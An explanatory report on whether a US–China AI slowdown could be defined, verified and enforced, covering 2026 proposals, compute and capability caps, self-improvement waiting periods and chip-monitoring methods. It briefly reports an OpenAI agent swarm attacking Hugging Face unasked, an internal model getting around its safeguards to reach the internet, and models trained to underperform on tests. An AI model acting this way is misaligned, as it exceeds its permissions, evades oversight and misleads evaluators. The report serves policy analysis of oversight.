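# Whether an international AI slowdown can be enforced without turning ambiguous breaches into crises

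## What an AI slowdown would be, and where governments stand

An AI slowdown is an agreed limit on how fast the capabilities of the most advanced AI systems may grow. Calls to slow or pause AI go back at least to 2023, and in 2026 the heads of the companies that build those systems joined those calls. A slowdown between states would have to bind at least the United States and China, and each would need to know whether the other was complying. Much of the evidence would be ambiguous. A burst of activity at a data centre, for example, might mean a forbidden training run or heavy use of a chatbot. The difficulty is to respond firmly enough to deter cheating, but not so firmly that a misreading sets off retaliation, sabotage or war.

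### Basic terms

A frontier lab is a company or state project that develops AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic and OpenAI, both American, figure most in the events of 2026. A lab builds a model in stages, of which pretraining is the longest and most expensive. During pretraining, the model acquires its general abilities from a very large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used in training, and it is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the last.

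Inference is the running of a trained model, whether to answer a customer or to write code inside the lab. That code can help build the model's successor, and if the successor is better at the same work, progress speeds up further. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in September that it was starting to happen across the industry and was the main reason AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. A slowdown that limited only training would leave part of the loop running, because the model's help with research comes from inference.

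Verification means gathering evidence and using it to judge whether a party is complying. Enforcement means any action to prevent, correct or penalise a breach. An inspector may discover that a lab's training run breaks a limit but have no power to stop it, while a government that has that power may not know that the run exists.

### Slowdown, halt, standard, warning

Amodei calls his version of a slowdown "pacing" and says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A halt would stop all development above some level. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for one in November, urging Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes stopping or pausing as "both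 infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

A slowdown is a milder policy than a halt but probably harder to police. Any large training run is suspect under a halt, whereas a slowdown allows some large runs, so inspectors have to tell the permitted ones from those that are too big or too early.

A safety standard sets the tests that a model must pass, usually before release, and does not directly limit the speed of development. According to ChinaTalk, labs that keep building but hold finished models back for longer testing have not slowed the growth of capabilities, whereas a limit on compute, or on the use of AI to automate AI research, would slow it. But a standard can also slow development if it applies before training and labs cannot yet meet it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026)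 reproduces a passage of Amodei's essay that gives an example. In late 2026 Anthropic decided that its next generation of models needed better security and better alignment (roughly, the fit between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend) than it then had, so it put off pretraining from November to January.

A warning arrangement would require less than any of these. States would have to give notice of large training runs but could then carry them out, so they could breach it only by failing to give notice. Notice might spare governments some surprises and get their officials used to talking to each other, but a state could announce a larger run every month and still comply fully.

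### The proposals of 2026

Amodei's September essay linked its goal to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026. Besides recursive self-improvement he gave a second reason for alarm, the incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face unasked. His plan had three steps:

1. Frontier labs give embedded evaluators, independent outsiders with continuing, employee-like access, the means to check safety practices and report incidents.
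2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

The plan's firmest commitment is the one that depends least on other countries. Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators and has since begun working with them. The third step, on which a slowdown between states would depend, came with a warning that compliance would be hard to verify, and Amodei paired it with continued American export controls on chips. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to work on alignment.

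The November essay outlines American legislation with five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (chiefly a waiting period before a new model may help to build the next), and pacing of the frontier itself. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei considered two ways to pace the frontier. The law could cap the computing power that companies spend on raising capabilities, or it could forbid them to train and deploy models beyond a certain capability without adequate safeguards. He prefers the second and would let a regulator set the thresholds. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he also wants the government to have the power to halt development temporarily. Such a law would provide for both verification and enforcement, but only in one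 country.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their essay hours later. They proposed a ceiling on how far AI may surpass people. The ceiling would rise in steps as a lab proved it could manage the risks of the next level. To measure the level, OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that labs calculate the score differently, so their figures are hard to compare. UA.News notes that the proposal leaves open the government's role and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

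Both companies have slowed themselves a little. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic's delay did not follow an incident, according to Amodei. Such steps involve some sacrifice and count as evidence of sincerity. But we can learn little from them about an agreement between rivals, because each company sets its own terms and decides when it has done enough.

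### Where governments stand

As of early December 2026, no government has agreed to slow down.

President Trump has opposed the idea since Amodei raised it. In September he answered that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). He dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax" in a call with Nvidia's chief executive, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, he declared the United States opposed to "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reports. But after the summit he said that he and Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", so long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), a report for The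 Epoch Times. Nothing more specific has followed.

Congress may act before the president does. According to The Business Times, Democratic gains in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely. In September, before those elections, Garekar (2026) wrote in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that significant legislation or global cooperation was unlikely until a major incident forced action.

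China's government also rebuffed the September proposal. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called on all parties to work together on AI. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Both were responding to a proposal for China to cooperate on pace and for Washington to keep advanced chips from China. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, speaking to the Associated Press, asked what cooperation on safety would look like for a country whose partner was restricting its access to frontier compute. China might respond differently to a proposal without the chip controls, but there is little sign that it would. Mint, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that senior executives in China's AI sector have generally not argued for slowing down and that their government treats AI as a source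 of growth and national power.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (Reuters, *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan*, 2026). The next day, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

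This understanding is the nearest thing to a shared limit on AI that the two governments have, but VOA found that no written statement from the talks contains it. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control in general but no limits on military systems, according to a Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The report also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. Bessent's own sentence contains two rules of different scope, one for any military decision and one for major actions, and neither government has published a way of checking compliance with either. The understanding also does not limit the speed of development. Bessent said in the same interview that it had nothing to do with the competition, in which American labs had to keep their lead.

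The competition has meanwhile intensified. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. But the governments have a new channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and the presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

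ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down without China's agreement and keep its lead for longer than most people suppose. It estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not train on the outputs of American models and copy proven methods. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy. The argument is a good one for a modest slowdown, but it depends on an estimate of how much Chinese progress comes from American work, which is hard to measure from outside. ChinaTalk itself expects limits on compute to use up a chunk of the lead. Once the lead was short, an American government would want to know what China was doing and to have a promise from China about it.

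### Five conditions

Such a promise can hold without producing crises only if five conditions are met. The parties must be able to define the restricted activity, observe enough of it, and do so without revealing more secrets than they will accept. Somebody must be able to judge a suspected breach before the parties act out of fear. The response to a breach must also deter cheating without destroying the agreement.

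A failure in any of these could be dangerous because each government would fear a rival gaining a decisive advantage, a lead so large that other states could no longer resist that rival. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If that is about right, a year of hidden work could put the follower ahead, and recursive self-improvement might then widen its lead. A president who believes that whoever wins AI wins will take doubtful evidence of a breach more seriously than he would in a customs case.

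If the definition of a slowdown is loose, two governments can each follow their own reading in good faith and still think the other is cheating. Anthropic's delay suggests how this could happen. The company postponed a large pretraining run but continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei admits will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News. Under a treaty, one government might call that permitted research and the other might call it evasion. Inspectors could not settle the dispute, because both governments would already agree on the facts.

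Poor monitoring does harm even when everyone complies. Officials who cannot see into a rival's data centres have to guess how much AI development is happening there, and cautious officials overestimate it. They may then start a secret programme as insurance. If the rival discovers it, its worst suspicions will seem to be confirmed.

Closer inspection would help, but it could expose secrets. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has for practical purposes the model itself, without paying to train it. Mistrust about such theft is already high. In September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, a charge that China's Commerce Ministry called groundless. Each side would suspect the other's inspectors of spying, and a government that shut them out to protect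 a legitimate secret would look the same as one hiding a breach.

Amodei describes a six-week delay as "very substantial" in the present race. By that measure, an inquiry of two or three months could finish after the suspected advantage had become real. A government that expects this has a reason to act while the facts are still in doubt, and its rival, which can foresee this, has a reason to prepare.

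Responses to a breach can fail by being too weak or too strong. If the penalty for a proven breach is small, a party can gain by cheating, and the honest party will eventually leave. If any breach ends the agreement, a single false alarm can restart the race and leave each government convinced that the other is untrustworthy.

Improving one of these points can make another worse. More inspection exposes more secrets, and a higher standard of proof takes longer to reach. A precise definition helps with nearly all of them, because inspectors know what to look for and there are fewer cases to dispute. Whether anyone can write one depends on which part of AI development the agreement restricts.

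## Which activity would be restricted

Governments have to limit something specific that a lab does or makes, because they cannot limit progress directly. Between them, the main proposals would limit five things: the computing used in a training run, the share of a lab's computing used to develop better models, the measured ability of the models, certain kinds of research, and the use of new models to build their successors. Inspectors would have to look for something different in each case, and cheats would have a different way to evade each limit.

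### A cap on training compute

The fullest draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would hold training below fixed limits, perhaps for decades. The proposal is for a halt, but a slowdown could use the same definitions with a higher cap, or with one that rises on a schedule.

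The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP require advance notice, monitoring and the written approval of American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs are unrestricted. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training done after pretraining, to prevent large improvements to powerful existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the main cap this low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

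The draft also forbids clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would notice the rule. Its purpose is to make an illegal run on hidden chips too slow to be worth trying. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second is a fair assumption. A run of 10^24 FLOP then takes:

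- on 1,000 chips, 10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days;
- on 16 chips, 10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years.

Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that the run would take two years on the 16 chips, assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast, and chips that are busy half the time. That is still a long time to hide a training run, and the model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

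A threshold that suits one purpose can be useless for another. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the American rule of November 16 on rented chips requires a licence when a foreign data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than roughly 760 H100s. On the assumptions above, that many chips would finish the run MIRI would forbid in about 38 days.

Someone could also try to combine small clusters. Sixty-three hidden groups of 16 chips have about as much computing power as the 1,000 chips in the example. The draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if fast connections link them or they work on the same job, and it restricts research into training across scattered sites.

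Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They instead propose limiting the number of operations used in training, which an inspector can estimate in advance.

### How a fixed cap loosens

The number of operations is a good proxy for capability only while labs get about the same result from each operation, but they get more every year. Scher and colleagues rely on Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimated that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year.

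After two years at that rate, a run at the cap would produce a model that would have needed nine times as much compute when the treaty began. After three years the factor is 27, and 16 hidden chips could finish in about 67 days the job that originally took them five years. The lower threshold is a hundredth of the cap, and 3^4.2 is about 100, so in a little over four years a run that nobody has to report could match one that the treaty originally prohibited.

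The true rate may now be higher, because the estimate dates from early 2024, before AI did much of the work at frontier labs. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published findings in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That figure covers one company's models, not algorithmic efficiency in general. But if efficiency did improve twice as fast, by a factor of nine a year, the hundredfold gap would close in about two years. Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold efficiency gain by itself, equal to around two years of ordinary progress.

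Pilz, Heim and Brown show in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, more actors can afford to train a model of a given performance, while those who could already afford it can train a better one. Cheaper chips therefore increase the number of actors who could break a cap expressed in operations, even though the cap itself stays the same.

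This loosening is a failure for MIRI's purposes, which is why the draft also restricts research, but for a slowdown it could almost be the intended result. Sevilla and Roldán, whom Scher and colleagues cite, found in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Better algorithms tripled that, so effective compute, which accounts for better methods, was growing 12- to 15-fold a year. If the cap stayed fixed and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow threefold a year, or about one and a half doublings instead of nearly four. But no government would have chosen this rate, and a discovery in one lab could suddenly change it.

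The MIRI draft's treatment of inference is also dated. It largely leaves inference unrestricted because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. Scher and colleagues warned that controls would have to cover inference too once models could substantially automate AI development. METR's evidence suggests that models can now do so, or nearly can.

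### A cap on the share of computing

A limit on how a lab divides its computing covers training and inference together. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary labs. Without a limit, a lab spends 66% of its computing on capabilities, made up of 64 points for research and development and 2 points for customer conversations that later feed into training. Other customer use takes 19%, and the rest goes to misuse monitors, other research and idle chips. Under the limit, capabilities work falls to 20% and customers get 51%. The lab keeps its chips and can earn more from them, so companies might resist this less than a rule that left the chips switched off.

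The scope of the restriction depends on which computing counts as "capabilities". Dean and Larsen include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Their central examples are experiments on algorithms and data, the generation or filtering of data, the training of more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these. They admit that "it's hard to give a crisp definition of this" and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a lab cannot get large capability gains from computing outside it. They may be right about a company whose domestic auditor has access to its logs, but between rival states, an argument over whether a project belongs inside the 20% could itself become a crisis.

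A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities work also loosens as a lab adds chips. A lab that cut that share from 66% to 20% would be using as much compute for capabilities work as before once it owned 3.3 times as many chips. A treaty would need to cap the total too, or lower the permitted share as data centres grew.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, instead suggests minimum shares for the work that governments want to encourage, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for capabilities. Recognising a paying customer is easier than classifying an experiment. But a lab could pay another company to generate training data and send it back, or could train on its own customers' conversations. The proposal would therefore forbid labs from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data.

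### Limits triggered by measured capability

A third kind of rule takes effect when models reach a certain level in tests. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes first specifying the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If labs passed that point, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or the spread of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not sure that slowing down would do more good than harm, and they like this approach partly because little would be lost if the danger never arrived.

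A capability limit comes closest to what governments care about, and better algorithms do not loosen it. But inspectors can only test a model that is at least partly trained. By the time they know that a lab has exceeded the limit, the weights exist and somebody can copy them. The lab may have exceeded it unintentionally, since it could not predict how capable the model would be either.

The score also depends on how hard the testers try. *Beyond Compute* points out that a model can make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem instead of one, and that cheap additions after training, such as teaching it to use a web browser, can improve it significantly. So two competent teams could put the same model on opposite sides of a threshold. A lab could also train its model to do badly on purpose. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training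 on the tested tasks and by searching the lab's research records for signs of it. It suggests a broad measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, with some private tests that labs cannot prepare for.

### Bans on named kinds of research

MIRI's draft restricts research into better algorithms because they would undermine a compute cap. The restriction covers training methods that would "significantly" increase the capabilities of general-purpose systems or "dramatically" reduce the computing they need. It also covers training spread over unmonitored sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, remains legal if it does not advance general abilities.

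Reasonable people will disagree about what "significantly" and "dramatically" mean, and a researcher often cannot know how large an improvement will be before finding it. The draft gives an international office the job of interpreting the boundary and moving it when conditions change. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a precedent. It made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment of its creation and let a commission decide what to release. But that law applied within one country, so the commission did not need the Soviet Union to agree to its decisions.

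The draft is stricter about training runs above 10^22 FLOP, which could use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors would read the training code and reject anything not on the list, without having to decide whether a new method was dangerous. The drawback is that harmless improvements would also have to wait for permission.

### Speed limits on self-improvement

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". A ban limited to such systems would forbid nothing today, and a lab could later comply by keeping one person in the process. Amodei's speed limit therefore also applies to partial automation.

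CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before its researchers may use a new model that "advances the frontier" to develop later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a qualified agency could extend the period, and Anthropic's own rule exempts safety work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor, because it slows the loop and gives people time to study a model before it helps build the next. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he had already suggested an international speed limit on self-improvement in his September essay, where he likened it to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and placed it at the very edge of what is possible.

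A waiting period amounts to a minimum age for the models that help with research. A two-week wait must have only a small effect. AI Futures Project proposes a much stronger rule, under which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier may assist AI research. This rule would restrict labs most if self-improvement turned out to be very fast, so people who doubt that it will be have less reason to object. The public would also usually have a model before the lab's own researchers could use it to help develop its successor.

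ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs trail American ones by six to seven months. If only American labs had to wait nine months, their researchers could end up with weaker models than their Chinese counterparts. A nine-month wait would therefore probably need an agreement with China, although a two-week wait would not.

The start of the waiting period is also open to dispute. Labs keep training a model after completing its first version, and Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. A lab could describe a much better model as an update of an old one and argue that its waiting period had already ended.

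### Five hard cases

The table applies each rule to the same five situations.

| | Compute cap | Share cap | Capability limit | Research ban | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reinforcement learning after pretraining** | Counts, if "training" includes it | Counts as capabilities work | Applies once tests show the gain | Applies to new methods only | Unclear whether the result is a new model |
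| **Training on another model's outputs** | Leaves out the work of the model that wrote them | Counts data made in the lab, not data bought outside | Applies once tests show the gain | Depends on whether the ban names it | Applies if a recent model wrote them |
| **Safety research that raises capability** | Counts if it involves a large run | Counts under a broad definition | Applies if the score rises | Open to dispute | Exempt at Anthropic |
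| **A military project** | Same number for everyone | Means little without customers | Requires outsiders to test the model | Depends on how general the system is | Applies only if the law covers state labs |
| **A compliant run with better algorithms** | Allows it | Allows it | Restricts it | Restricts it if the algorithm came from banned work | Delays only the model's use in research |

When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Labs now depend much more on later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its weights are adjusted according to which attempts succeed. A cap that covered only pretraining would therefore miss a good deal of training. MIRI's draft includes reinforcement learning in its definition of training but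 does not make clear whether successive runs on the same model count together toward the limit. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each stay under the post-training limit but would total nine times that limit. It is also unclear how to count the model's attempts at tasks, which use much of the compute. Dean and Larsen class them as internal inference. A government could do the same under a treaty that limited only training, and its rival could call that fraud.

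Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, lets a lab transfer abilities without repeating the computing that produced them. A large model from before the treaty could generate training data for a small one that stays under the cap. MIRI's inspectors could catch this in runs above 10^22 FLOP, because they would see the training data and because the list of approved techniques covers methods of generating data. Nobody would inspect smaller runs. Distillation also makes equal caps unequal in effect, since labs that train on the outputs of a rival's models get more out of each permitted operation. American negotiators would probably insist on a ban, but Chinese negotiators might see it as another way to preserve the American lead.

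Safety research is hard to restrict because most of it, AI Futures Project expects, will also advance capabilities. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. If the rule exempts safety research, labs will relabel capabilities projects as safety work. If the rule counts it, as Dean and Larsen's does, safety research must come out of the same 20% as everything else, when the point of slowing down is to do more of it. AI Futures Project proposes making labs publish the code and results of their safety computing, so that a lab doing capabilities work there would be funding research that also benefits its competitors. Auditors would then not have to judge which projects are really safety research, a judgement they would often get wrong. But labs might keep their best code out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less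 relevant. Even with publication, the group's forecast assumes that the 25% for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of direct work, which doubles the real allowance for capabilities.

The American proposals fit military projects badly, which leaves them far from a treaty. Minimum shares for customers make sense for a company, but a defence laboratory has no customers. A government could also move researchers and chips out of a company into a secret programme, which would make the company's figures look better. A compute cap is the fairest rule here because the same limit of 10^24 FLOP would apply to an army and a chatbot firm. But MIRI's draft allows more automated checks and fewer foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, where a state would be most likely to cheat. Scher and colleagues concede that other parties may find this difference unfair.

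Better algorithms can let a lab produce a far stronger model than anyone expected while staying under the cap and reporting truthfully. Only a capability limit deals with this case directly. Under any of the other rules, the rival government sees a sudden jump in ability and has to decide whether it came from better algorithms or a hidden data centre.

### Precise rules and rules about purpose

Numerical caps have a good record in arms control, at least for avoiding disputes over wording. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, so compliance did not depend on whether a test was judged provocative or destabilising. A cap on FLOP works the same way, except that better algorithms make each FLOP three times as effective every year, while the destructive power of a kiloton stays fixed.

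Rules about purpose do not go out of date like this. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk itself. Independent assessors with access to each company would estimate its chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the law might require that chance to stay below 1% a month. Unlike a compute cap, this rule would reward a lab for using safer but less efficient methods. But nobody can measure such a risk the way they can measure an explosion, and AI Futures Project accepts that this subjectivity makes the rule more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, raised a similar objection to Amodei's plan, which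 he thinks gives great attention to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials in charge of it. Under a treaty, some of those officials would work for the rival country.

MIRI's draft combines both kinds of rule in a dangerous way. It defines superintelligence by its ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could test for that, so the draft adds a presumption that any unauthorised development beyond the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. This saves inspectors from having to prove intent. But a lab that exceeded the cap through a counting error would also be presumed to be trying to build something that could kill everyone, and the draft permits other states to take what it calls Protective Actions against such attempts.

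It would be safer to judge breaches by numerical thresholds and use capability tests only to decide when those thresholds need to change. AI Futures Project recommends a similar approach for American law, using measured capabilities to adjust the required shares of computing. Such adjustments would be harder to make under a treaty. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body may change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council approves it, and the United States and China each have a veto. A government whose labs had just found a better algorithm would have a strong reason to veto a lower threshold. Negotiators could reduce that temptation by writing a schedule of changes into the treaty from the start, so that both governments would have to agree to stop a reduction. Algorithms would sometimes improve faster or slower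 than the schedule allowed for, but both sides would know the limits in advance.

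## What outsiders can observe of a frontier lab

To check any of these limits, a government has to know how many AI chips its rival has and what those chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide this task in two. Inspectors must confirm that a lab used its declared computing as it claims, and that the country has no undeclared computing at known or hidden data centres. Both this survey and a similar one, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), assume that the cheat is a well-resourced state determined to hide what it is doing. Several methods that would satisfy a regulator overseeing domestic companies would not work against such a state.

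### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Secret sites may be hard to detect, and as training across scattered sites improves, many small ones could replace one large one. Chips are easier to track because only a few companies can make them. Inspectors would first establish where the chips are, either from declarations and visits or by monitoring the factories, and then make sure they stayed there. Visits require no new technology, so inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install security cameras as soon as governments let them in.

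Sales records are weaker evidence than an in-person count. They show who bought a chip, but a smuggler may have moved it since, or a foreign company may be renting it. Records from American suppliers also leave out the chips that China makes for itself, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well. Companies have been buying AI chips for years without an international register, so inspectors doing the first count would have to trace a very large number of them.

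Small errors in the chip count matter a lot under a low cap. If a country has a million H100-equivalents and inspectors cannot account for 1% of them, the 10,000 missing chips could complete a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, on the assumptions used earlier for MIRI's cap. The same count would still rule out a secret project with 100,000 chips.

Inspectors could also check a chip's location without visiting it. A new chip, or a small processor added beside an existing one, would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show its maximum distance from each server. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Inspectors might learn only the chip's general location. The chip would use a secret key to prove its identity, but anyone who extracted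 the key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart think the method would probably need chips with better protection against tampering.

### Looking for undeclared sites

A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much power. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, and its substation and cooling equipment would show up in satellite images. A site with 1,000 chips needs about 1.4 megawatts, which is ordinary for a factory, and 16 chips need little more than 20 kilowatts. Satellite images and electricity records can therefore reveal the largest sites but will miss many smaller ones. They also give little idea of what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements to more robust methods.

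Intelligence agencies can look for sites of any size. Arms control treaties use the term "national technical means" for a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools that work without the other side's help. Baker and colleagues would add human sources and cyber operations. The main advantage of intelligence is that a government can start without a treaty or anybody's permission. But third parties will struggle to check the findings, and a government with a source inside a rival's lab will not want to reveal that source. Spying is also an adversarial way to monitor a partner, and an agency that breaks into a lab's network to look for violations could steal the model.

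Whistleblowers may be the best hope of finding a small project, because even a small project needs staff. Baker and colleagues favour programmes that encourage staff to report a narrow range of violations in private. If 200 people know about a secret project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With 20 people it falls to about 18%. A state would choose its staff for loyalty and might threaten their families, so the true chances could be much lower. A project that used AI models for most of its research would also need fewer people, leaving fewer who could report it.

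### Inside a declared site

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors using ordinary methods would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. They would work beside the staff of labs and data centres, question them and examine the hardware. They could also have AI agents search the company's records for possible violations, which people would then review. This is convincing for a large commercial lab, where thousands of people and a long trail of messages would have to match a false story, but less so for a state project whose managers have prepared for the visit. Baker and colleagues note that interviews can expose inconsistencies, though their value depends on how well accomplices lie. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could abuse them.

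None of this directly shows an inspector what a rack of chips is computing. One of the simpler technical measures would make large training runs impractical, so inspectors would not need to know. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips into sets of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones to the outside. In training, the sets have to exchange updates to the whole model repeatedly. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, one update is 200 gigabytes. A set serving customers at 10,000 tokens (word fragments) a second sends out only about 40 kilobytes a second. At that speed, a single update would take almost two months to send. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code.

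A limit on connections permits every kind of inference, including the model's attempts at tasks in reinforcement learning. It also cannot distinguish a customer's question from one asked by the lab's own researchers. It would help enforce a cap on pretraining but do little to enforce a cap on the share of computing.

Inspectors could get a closer view from network taps, which are devices vetted by both sides that copy the data passing between chips. They could then compare this data with the work the lab declared. Engineers could add taps to existing data centres, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware. FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees) would go further by putting a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it works with. An enclosure around the two might destroy the chip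 if anyone tampered with it.

The most complete view would come from the AI chip. Some chips can already provide attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of what software they are running. Nvidia's chips also have a protected mode that can run code both sides have approved without showing either side the other's data. This would help enforce capability limits, since inspectors could confirm that the model they tested was the one the lab had trained or deployed. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Either China would also have to trust an American design or the United States a Chinese one, and Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems.

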